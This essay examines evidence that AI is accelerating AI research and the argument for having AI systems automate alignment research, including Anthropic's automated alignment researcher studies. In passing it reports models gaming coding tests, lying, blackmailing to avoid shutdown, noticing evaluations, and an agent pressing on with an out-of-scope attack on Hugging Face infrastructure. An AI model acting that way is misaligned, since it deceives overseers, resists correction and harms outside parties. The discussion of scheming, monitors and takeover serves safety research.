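Brand checked whether research had sped up across academic fields, using arXiv's records of papers from the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000 of them. Annual paper counts in the AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years. In most other fields, they had risen only slightly and recently, if at all. Much of the growth was in papers about language models, which more than 40% of the sampled computer science papers mentioned.

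Output per person was roughly flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 were named on more papers a year than before, but the number of authors on each paper had also grown. Papers did not contain more theorems either.

Brand then tested whether AI had at least made papers more reliable by having an AI model review 4,800 mathematical proofs from different years. If authors were routinely checking their proofs with AI before posting them, the errors AI can catch should have become rarer. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before, and some of the additional errors were simple slips in algebra. This suggests that many researchers weren't yet using the AI help available to them.

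Most of Brand's data end in 2025, before the strongest current models existed and before the doubling in combinatorics that METR observed. They are good evidence that the language models of 2023 to 2025 did not transform academic research, but little evidence about those of late 2026. Brand's explanations could still apply to newer models. Scientists are used to developing a few good ideas a year, they need time to understand what AI produces, and some have to test their results in the physical world. Heavy use of the best models is also expensive.

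AI can benefit individual scientists more than science as a whole. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million papers, counting all kinds of AI methods, not only language models. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The comparison can't show that AI caused the higher output, since ambitious and well-funded scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools. AI-assisted research also covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and it tends to concentrate where data are plentiful. This narrowing is a problem in any field whose most important questions have little data.

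One prominent estimate of a large speed-up cannot be relied on. In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. The paper drew wide attention because it seemed to measure AI's effect on discovery in a real laboratory. In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper, saying it had no confidence in the data or the research.

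### The speed of AI research

The evidence of a speed-up is stronger for AI research, the field that safety research has to keep up with. For a long time, this evidence consisted mainly of researchers' beliefs about their own productivity, which can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. An AI agent that attempted some of the same tasks often wrote code that passed every automatic test, but its code very rarely passed human review. The tools were from early 2025 and far weaker than today's, but the results still show why a survey of users can't establish a speed-up.

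Counting output avoids self-deception but can miss changes in quality. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR tried to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on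 benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

No outside group had previously reported such access to a leading lab's research data, but readers can't check most of what METR saw. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR could not say whether safety research's share was growing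 or shrinking.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. A combined index is useful because a single benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything on it correctly. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wrote in its report that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two years (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

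The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

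Unreleased models make the case for an acceleration much stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress, but that interpretation is hard to maintain once Anthropic's internal models are included. Mowshowitz adds that many experts had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models the effects of AI on AI development, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

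All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work whose success is harder to define. This includes much of what makes a researcher valuable, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. METR also believed that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

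In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same document, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

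### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can improve its models faster without help from AI, for example by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. METR called that judgement very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

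Computing power could still explain much of the change. A company needs it for the many smaller experiments that test researchers' ideas, as well as for the final training of a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers suddenly produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power to test them. Once Tadepalli accounts for that increase, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

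The calculation uses a model from Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if experiment compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. In Tadepalli's account, AI would still have started the acceleration by making extra experiments worthwhile. If that account is right, a government could slow the acceleration by restricting the computing power available for experiments.

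### What doubled progress implies about researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, tried to work out how much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, begins with a common way of measuring AI capabilities:

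effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that has the same effect as more computing power. For example, a technique that halves the computation needed to train a model is equivalent to doubling the number of chips. Researchers produce these multipliers, while training compute grows as the company buys hardware.

Because the two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose training compute used to contribute *a* to the yearly growth rate and better methods contributed *b*, so progress ran at *a* + *b*. If progress now runs at 2(*a* + *b*) and training compute still contributes only *a*, better methods must contribute *a* + 2*b*, which is 2 + *a*/*b* times their old contribution. If training compute and methods used to contribute equally, methods now improve three times as fast. If training compute contributed half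 as much as methods, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need experiments to find better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a form that economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must increase fourfold to double the rate of research progress and ninefold to triple it. The resulting estimate is that AI has sped up researchers' labour about 4 to 9 times.

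That range describes the start of an acceleration, and sustaining it takes more. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Anthropic used to make up for this by hiring people and buying computing power. When it uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, it needs labour to grow faster than hiring allows. AI therefore has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months at that pace, the necessary labour speed-up may be about tenfold, although it could be substantially higher or lower.

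A tenfold labour speed-up is more than giving every researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold, which is close to the estimate. This is only modest support for it, because developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

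The result is sensitive to each assumption. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, as the data from all companies suggest, methods need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the labour speed-up is around 3. Greenblatt's weights, which make labour slightly more important, lower Cotra's range from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. If Anthropic has increased experiment compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli argues, a labour speed-up of 2 to 3 would be enough at the start. A tenfold speed-up is possible, but the public evidence is also compatible with a much smaller one.

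In Cotra's model, which uses a Cobb-Douglas function, additional labour can always make up for scarce computing power, though less and less efficiently. The speedup therefore has no fixed limit, whereas under the bottleneck formula, Amdahl's law, the work that AI can't accelerate sets one. In the model, a hundred times as much labour would speed up improvements in methods tenfold. In practice, clever researchers can get more out of each experiment, but probably not indefinitely, so the model may work well for small changes and fail for very large ones.

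Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, which holds that faster labour should make little difference unless computing power also grows faster. He thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he had always considered more plausible. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the doubling is weaker evidence against the strict view than Davidson supposes, because labour and compute both grew faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

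Whether the acceleration feeds on itself depends on whether AI speeds up whole fields of research. Cotra calculates by simple extrapolation that if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Davidson thinks the evidence for a runaway process like this is far from overwhelming and that it could go either way. Even without a runaway process, he expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times faster.

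## The argument that AI can do the research that makes AI safe

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to work out how to align it. Suppose that alignment would take today's researchers twenty years, and that at the old pace companies would have built superintelligence in ten. If AI makes development five times faster, those ten years shrink to two, and alignment research has to go ten times faster to finish first. The numbers are invented, but they show why many researchers doubt that human labour will be enough. The case for using AI labour has five premises:

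1. Aligning superintelligence takes more research than humans can finish in time.
2. AI able to do that research arrives before AI that is too dangerous to use.
3. People can tell good alignment research from bad, or can train AI that does it well.
4. The AI does the work honestly.
5. Enough AI labour goes to safety soon enough.

If all five hold, AI systems can do the missing research, and developers will know how to align superintelligence before they build it.

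Premise 1 is the reason for the plan, and the other four must hold for the plan to work. If premise 2 is false, the AI is never both useful enough and safe enough at the same time. If premise 3 is false, AI systems produce a mass of papers that nobody can sort. If premise 4 is false, an AI could hide flaws in the methods meant to keep it under control. If premise 5 is false, the research is good but comes too late.

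A plan that depends on four conditions can be doubtful even when each condition is likely to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four holding would be only 41% (0.8⁴). Nobody knows the real odds, and they can change together. For instance, a slower pace of AI development would give people more time to judge the research, test the AI's honesty and put more labour into safety.

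### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases a detailed version of the argument on two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps build more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely help make more capable systems safe to use, and those systems then help with this work.

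At any time, people can safely handle only a certain range of AI capabilities, and the danger is that the capability loop pushes AI beyond it. According to Carlsmith, the safety loop can prevent this by extending the range quickly enough, or by helping people to recognise the danger and hold development back. Besides doing alignment research, AI systems could fix security holes that a rogue AI might exploit, watch for signs of rogue AI, and develop the monitoring technology that an agreement to limit AI would need. If human researchers still limit the pace of safety research while AI takes over capabilities research, Carlsmith expects disaster unless alignment is fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal.

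Carlsmith's main goal is an "alignment MVP", a term he adapts from Leike's "minimal viable product". Leike's system only had to speed up alignment research, but Carlsmith's must safely do all the intellectual work of that research at least as well as the top human experts.

He compares two routes to superintelligence. In one, people do all the alignment research themselves, and in the other, they build an alignment MVP first. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could succeed without help, they could also succeed by building an MVP first, and probably sooner. They might also be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't align superintelligence directly.

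The logic is sound but guarantees little in practice, because the only MVP people can build might be the aligned superintelligence itself. The plan needs a much weaker system that is good enough at research and much easier to align. Carlsmith thinks such a system is probably possible, since superintelligence should bring difficulties of its own. He accepts that others may think automating the research safely would require solving nearly the whole alignment problem.

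People could still supervise the work of an alignment MVP. AI systems could continue their research while people review the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. This avoids the delay of waiting for a person to approve every paper, but later work may already depend on a mistake by the time someone finds it.

Critics sometimes mock the plan as getting AI to do our "alignment homework". Carlsmith answers that people rarely make this complaint about handing AI their coding or cancer research. The comparison shows that delegating research to AI is not strange in itself. Alignment is still a special case, because researchers are using AI to find out whether AI can be trusted.

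### How each generation of AI could align the next

Under the stepwise plan, an AI that matches the best human researchers doesn't need to align a system vastly smarter than itself, which it may be unable to do. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) describes a chain in which each generation of AI aligns a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

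In Clymer's example, developers first train agents on machine learning research tasks that would take a human expert twelve months and that people can still check reliably. They then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system then builds one that people can also trust in other fields, such as diplomacy. This works only if each system is capable of the job it is given, so building a trustworthy 24-month agent must be a task that would take a human expert about twelve months.

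The weaker agents also need a way to judge the stronger one. Many of them could divide the work of checking it, or they could test it on questions whose answers they have and it doesn't. For example, they might collect past events that are hard to predict, hide the outcomes from the stronger agent during its training, and score its forecasts.

Clymer argues that the first agents only have to follow instructions on research tasks similar to those they trained on. They don't have to be trustworthy in every situation. They also don't have to pass what he calls the "god emperor test", a very demanding standard that an AI meets only if it would leave democratic institutions in charge when given total power. He thinks most people would fail it. Clymer hopes that AI that follows instructions in some situations will build AI that follows them in more, so that partial alignment grows into nearly full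 alignment.

The chain also has to survive many steps. If each step doubles the length of the tasks an agent can do, ten steps lead from one-year tasks to tasks of about a thousand years. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has about an 82% chance of surviving all ten. At 90% a step, the chance is about 35%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody repairs faults along the way. Careful testing between steps would improve the odds, but the odds would be worse if a flawed system passed on its flaws and helped to hide them.

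Small changes can still add up to a large one, and the last AI in the chain will face situations quite unlike those the first one trained on. Clymer answers that the labour available for oversight grows as the systems being overseen become more capable.

A reader who commented on Clymer's essay thought the problem was at the start of the chain, because Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. A program can check whether Claude has tampered with the tests for its code, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI system has made it more trustworthy. Clymer agreed that people have to align the first system themselves, but argued that it doesn't need to be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. No such system exists yet, since even OpenAI's "research intern" works under human direction.

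### Whether people could do the research without AI

If alignment is easy, people may be able to finish the research themselves. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence for this. Early in 2025, heavy use of reinforcement learning seemed to be making models less aligned. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and in experiments most leading models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

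Anthropic measures such behaviour mainly by automated auditing. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then judges the conversation. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Simple remedies worked surprisingly well. Adding some training data reduced the measured rate of harmful behaviour by agents, such as blackmail, to practically zero.

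Leike warns that this is still alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once models act in ways people can't follow, developers will be improving a score they can't inspect or fully trust. Models also sometimes notice they are being tested. Leike thinks this explains only a small part of Claude's improvement, but can't say how much it affects other companies' models.

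The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 showed how much can still go wrong outside such tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes METR's investigation of the attack. One of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope of its task, but concluded that the agents should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were already doing it.

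*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, also gives a fairly good assessment of current models but raises concerns about future ones. Ryan Greenblatt thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he estimates that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and large investments in safety. If this one researcher's estimate is roughly right, a small human effort is unlikely to be enough. In a 2025 talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith said he didn't want to bank on the problem being easy, because "humans are slow, and there aren't that many of them".

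Premise 1 would also fail if no amount of research could align superintelligence. Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, partly because human values conflict with one another and change over time. AI may help to change those values. For example, people who talk with AI systems every day may become more willing to let them act independently, and would then judge the same behaviour by a different standard.

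Another reason is that there are theoretical limits to what anyone can prove about a complex system. Großmann cites recent proofs about checking whether an AI system has a given alignment property for every possible input. For ordinary neural networks the problem is "NP-hard", which means no known method can solve every case without the computing time growing explosively as the networks get larger. For systems able to carry out any computation it is "undecidable", which means no procedure can always give the right answer. Tests can't settle the question either, because any finite number of them leaves most inputs unexamined. Even very rare failures matter at scale, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

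Großmann also argues that aligned systems can form badly behaved groups. He cites Shen and colleagues, who compared single agents with organisations of several agents, using models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse when judged by the constitution's ethical principles. Großmann acknowledges that the study doesn't show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

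The mathematical results rule out a general method that can certify every system, but they don't rule out building a particular system that is safe enough. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will finish running, but programmers can prove that many particular programs will. AI developers could likewise choose designs that are easier to check. Großmann accepts that AI can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and the first automated researchers may not have to do much more than that.

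His point about groups is a greater problem for the plan, which relies on thousands of AI researchers working together. Testing one of them won't show how they behave as a group. If he is right that developers must keep re-establishing alignment as AI and society change, the research will never be finished, though AI labour could still be valuable for this ongoing work. If alignment is out of reach, Carlsmith thinks automated research could at least provide evidence of the danger and help persuade people not to build superintelligence.

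### Whether useful AI arrives before dangerous AI

Premise 2 requires what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to radically improve safety but can't yet take power from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Stronger precautions can lengthen this period. Better computer security, for example, lets people use a more capable system without giving it a way to escape.

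Carlsmith regards three problems as real possibilities. There may be no sweet spot, any sweet spot may be too short to use because AI is advancing so quickly, or people may fail to get good research out of systems that can do it. If AI systems become able to take over, people can keep using them for research only if there is good reason to trust the systems' motives.

In his follow-up Q&A for the podcast *Bankless* (2023), Yudkowsky objected that the plan is circular, since people would have to align the AI before it would help them. He added that alignment is one of the worst tasks to delegate, because to do it well an AI has to understand computers, human psychology and how intelligent adversaries might exploit a system. He thought that if people could get useful help from an AI at all, they should ask for something narrower that might prevent others from building dangerous AI, such as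 research on nanotechnology. Claims about the strength of a material are also easier to check than claims about alignment.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, add that a human-level AI would fail at alignment as people have. In a passage that Clymer quotes, they argue that solving alignment needs an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody can trust such an AI until alignment is solved.

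Leike has held since 2022 that the AI doesn't have to be smarter than the best human experts. In *Alignment is not solved*, he adds that people will be able to understand what a human-level AI researcher does, since it will be working in their own field. He argues that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, such an AI can too. This reply assumes that humans can, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

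Clymer offers a way around this disagreement. Thousands of AI systems, each able to do a year-long research project, might together achieve more than any genius, although none would be smarter than a good human researcher. He sees no reason why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher should suddenly want to take over. But this assumes that the original is trustworthy, and Clymer accepts that AI systems might scheme by default.

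Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculated how much research such copies could do. He imagined a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. Copies of it running on the same chips would produce about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If 100 tokens equalled one second of a human researcher's work, the copies would do as much work as 200,000 people. Because each copy would also think faster than a person, Finnveden expressed this as about 15,000 researchers each doing 15 months of work every month.

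To use this labour, a cautious company with a lead over its rivals could keep pace with them until its next model would be too dangerous, then stop and put all its computing power into alignment. A three-month lead would give it the work of 15,000 researchers over almost four years.

Finnveden admitted that he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. If the true figure were 1,000, the company would get a tenth as much research. It might also get far less if people had to check everything, and it would lose its lead if someone stole the model. Finnveden thought AI would probably become useful for alignment at about the same time as for capabilities research. By the time it could triple the speed of alignment research, superintelligence might be only months or years away. He argued that automation could rescue a bad situation, but he thought a collective slowdown would be much safer.

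Yudkowsky worries that alignment research teaches AI about dangerous subjects. Carlsmith replies that leading models have already read about human psychology and computer security, because they learn from internet text. Keeping this knowledge from them would require a very different kind of training. Leike argued in his 2022 proposal that an AI doing alignment research wouldn't need access to the open internet. Isolating the AI in this way would make it safer to use as long as the isolation held, but it didn't hold for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

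AI agents can already do some alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had found training methods that reduced ten known alignment failures. AI has therefore become useful for this kind of research before becoming able to take over. Nobody has shown that AI will also be able to do the alignment research that superintelligence requires before it can take over.

### Whether people can delegate work they don't understand

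Even a safe and capable AI might not much help people who don't know what to ask it for. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert can't make the client understand that this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to be like the client, and he thinks their ignorance will limit the results more than any weakness of the AI.

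In one of his examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. The model predicts what text would usually follow such a question, without working out whether the plan is good. Researchers look inside the model, find no sign that it is trying to deceive them, and wrongly conclude that they can trust its answer.

Developers now train models to answer questions, not only to predict text, so this mistake is less likely. Wentworth expected real failures to be subtler anyway. People can correct a mistake only if they notice it, so trial and error won't help a client who can't tell that anything is wrong. An AI trained by people with mistaken ideas about alignment may learn to repeat them, a concern that *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

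Leike's plan assumes that people can judge alignment ideas more easily than they can produce them. In the 2022 proposal, he argued that if people couldn't recognise a good idea even with help from AI, they also wouldn't know to adopt one that a human had written. A critical review published below Wentworth's essay similarly argues that if checking ideas were no easier than inventing them, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else.

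These replies show that delegating research isn't hopeless, but people recognise a colleague's good work partly because they know the colleague is trying to do it well, and they may not know this about an AI. How much people can delegate therefore depends on whether they can judge the research (premise 3) and trust the AI that does it (premise 4). Even those who disagree with Wentworth can use his advice, which is that anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research should first learn as much as possible about the hard parts of the problem, since even partial understanding makes for a better client.

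### Alternatives to automating the research

Carlsmith considers several ways superintelligence might become safe without automated alignment research. Alignment could be easy, or AI could advance slowly enough for human researchers to finish in time. People can't change how hard alignment is, and slowing AI down would require a deliberate choice. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes slow progress less likely.

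Governments and companies could create more time with a long global pause, or agree never to build superintelligence. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important but doubts that the world will manage a pause long enough for human researchers to do all the work.

A pause would also allow time to make people better at research. Carlsmith reports that, as of early 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to those with enhanced intelligence. Enhanced people would probably have human values from the start, whereas developers have to train values into an AI. But biological enhancement and brain implants would take a long time to develop, and the people who received them would still work at roughly human speed.

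Whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program, would avoid that limit. The program could work faster than a person and be copied many times. Nobody can do this yet. AI might help develop the technology, but Carlsmith expects that companies would still have to hold back more capable AI in the meantime.

Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to rely on any of these alternatives, and he says much the same of automation. He thinks automation has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways. It could also do harm if companies used it as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, or if people became complacent because they expected AI to solve the problem.

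Carlsmith therefore wants to automate safety research and also restrain AI development. A pause would achieve most during the sweet spot, when AI could use the extra time to do a lot of safety research. But he admits that waiting until then is risky, because AI would be closer to being able to take over, and companies that had raced to get there might not stop. An earlier pause would produce less research, but it would give companies and governments practice in slowing down together.

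## What AI systems have achieved in alignment research so far

The most direct evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from two studies that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. In both, teams of Claude agents, called automated alignment researchers (AARs), proposed, tested and improved training methods with little human help. A program could score the results in both studies, and the agents scored higher than human researchers. Anthropic sells Claude and so has an interest in that outcome, but it has released the code for both experiments, so outsiders can repeat them.

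### Weak teachers and strong students

The April study worked on a small-scale version of the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team took on in 2023, which is how people can supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Nobody has a superhuman AI to experiment on, so researchers use a setup called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and a stronger model takes the place of the superhuman AI. The weak model labels a set of training examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. In the worst case, the strong model copies the mistakes and ends up no better than the weak one. Ideally, it learns from the labels what the task is and does it as well as its own abilities allow.

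Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0.97 would require getting 79.4% right.

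In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher and the student were small open models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. Within five days, after 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of work.

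Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the student on only half of the examples, favouring those whose labels agreed with those of similar examples, because a label that disagrees with the labels of similar examples is more likely to be a mistake by the teacher. Another method, with a PGR of 0.68, started with the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then moved on to the full set in smaller steps.

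Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and check the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This fits Leike's assumption that alignment ideas are easier to judge than to produce. But Leike co-wrote the study, and the people who checked the methods knew the problem well and were checking ones that had already scored highly.

The comparison with humans is uneven because the two authors tuned existing methods rather than trying to invent new ones. They also spent only 112 hours on the problem, assuming eight-hour days, while the agents spent 800. The result is therefore better evidence of what a large amount of cheap labour can do than of how good each idea was. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are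 worth trying. But the experiments have to be varied. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

### Whether the April methods worked elsewhere

The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well the best method works. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data no longer gave an independent check, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and used the scores to decide what to try next. For a better check, the researchers tested two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, in which the student judged whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. The researchers could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself.

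The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths but only 0.47 on code, which was still about double the best human-tuned result. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths and made the student worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the range of chance. The technical report identifies the method as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic described it as the agents' most effective, so the trial doesn't show how the highest-scoring method would have performed. The researchers suspect that the signal they extracted from Sonnet was too weak, because they only asked it to choose between two answers with a single letter. One failed trial is weak evidence against the approach,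 but the study contains no example of a discovered method improving a model that people use.

### Ten known failures

The August study took on a more routine part of safety work, training a model out of a known bad habit. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that researchers had already studied widely:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- deception
- hallucination
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violations
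- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- concealing uncertainty
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, each in a small open model with about two to seven billion parameters.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same loop. An agent read the survey and the latest results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. It had to finish the paper before testing the method, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper. The agent then trained the target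 model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then combined the fractions using the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. Suppose a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks but only 0.1 on a third. The ordinary average is 0.63, but the geometric mean is 0.43. A method that closes 0.6 of the gap on all three benchmarks ranks higher, with a score of 0.6. If a method makes no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by solving only part of the problem. The program also disqualified methods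 that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The researchers also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, agents given only one benchmark to optimise produced methods that didn't generalise, which suggests that the variety of benchmarks was essential.

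The most independent check used Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri runs the kind of automated audit that Leike relied on when he judged recent models to be better aligned. Chen and colleagues used it to run conversations of one, three and five turns, and didn't use the results to choose between methods. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than the untrained model on almost every combination of failure type and conversation length.

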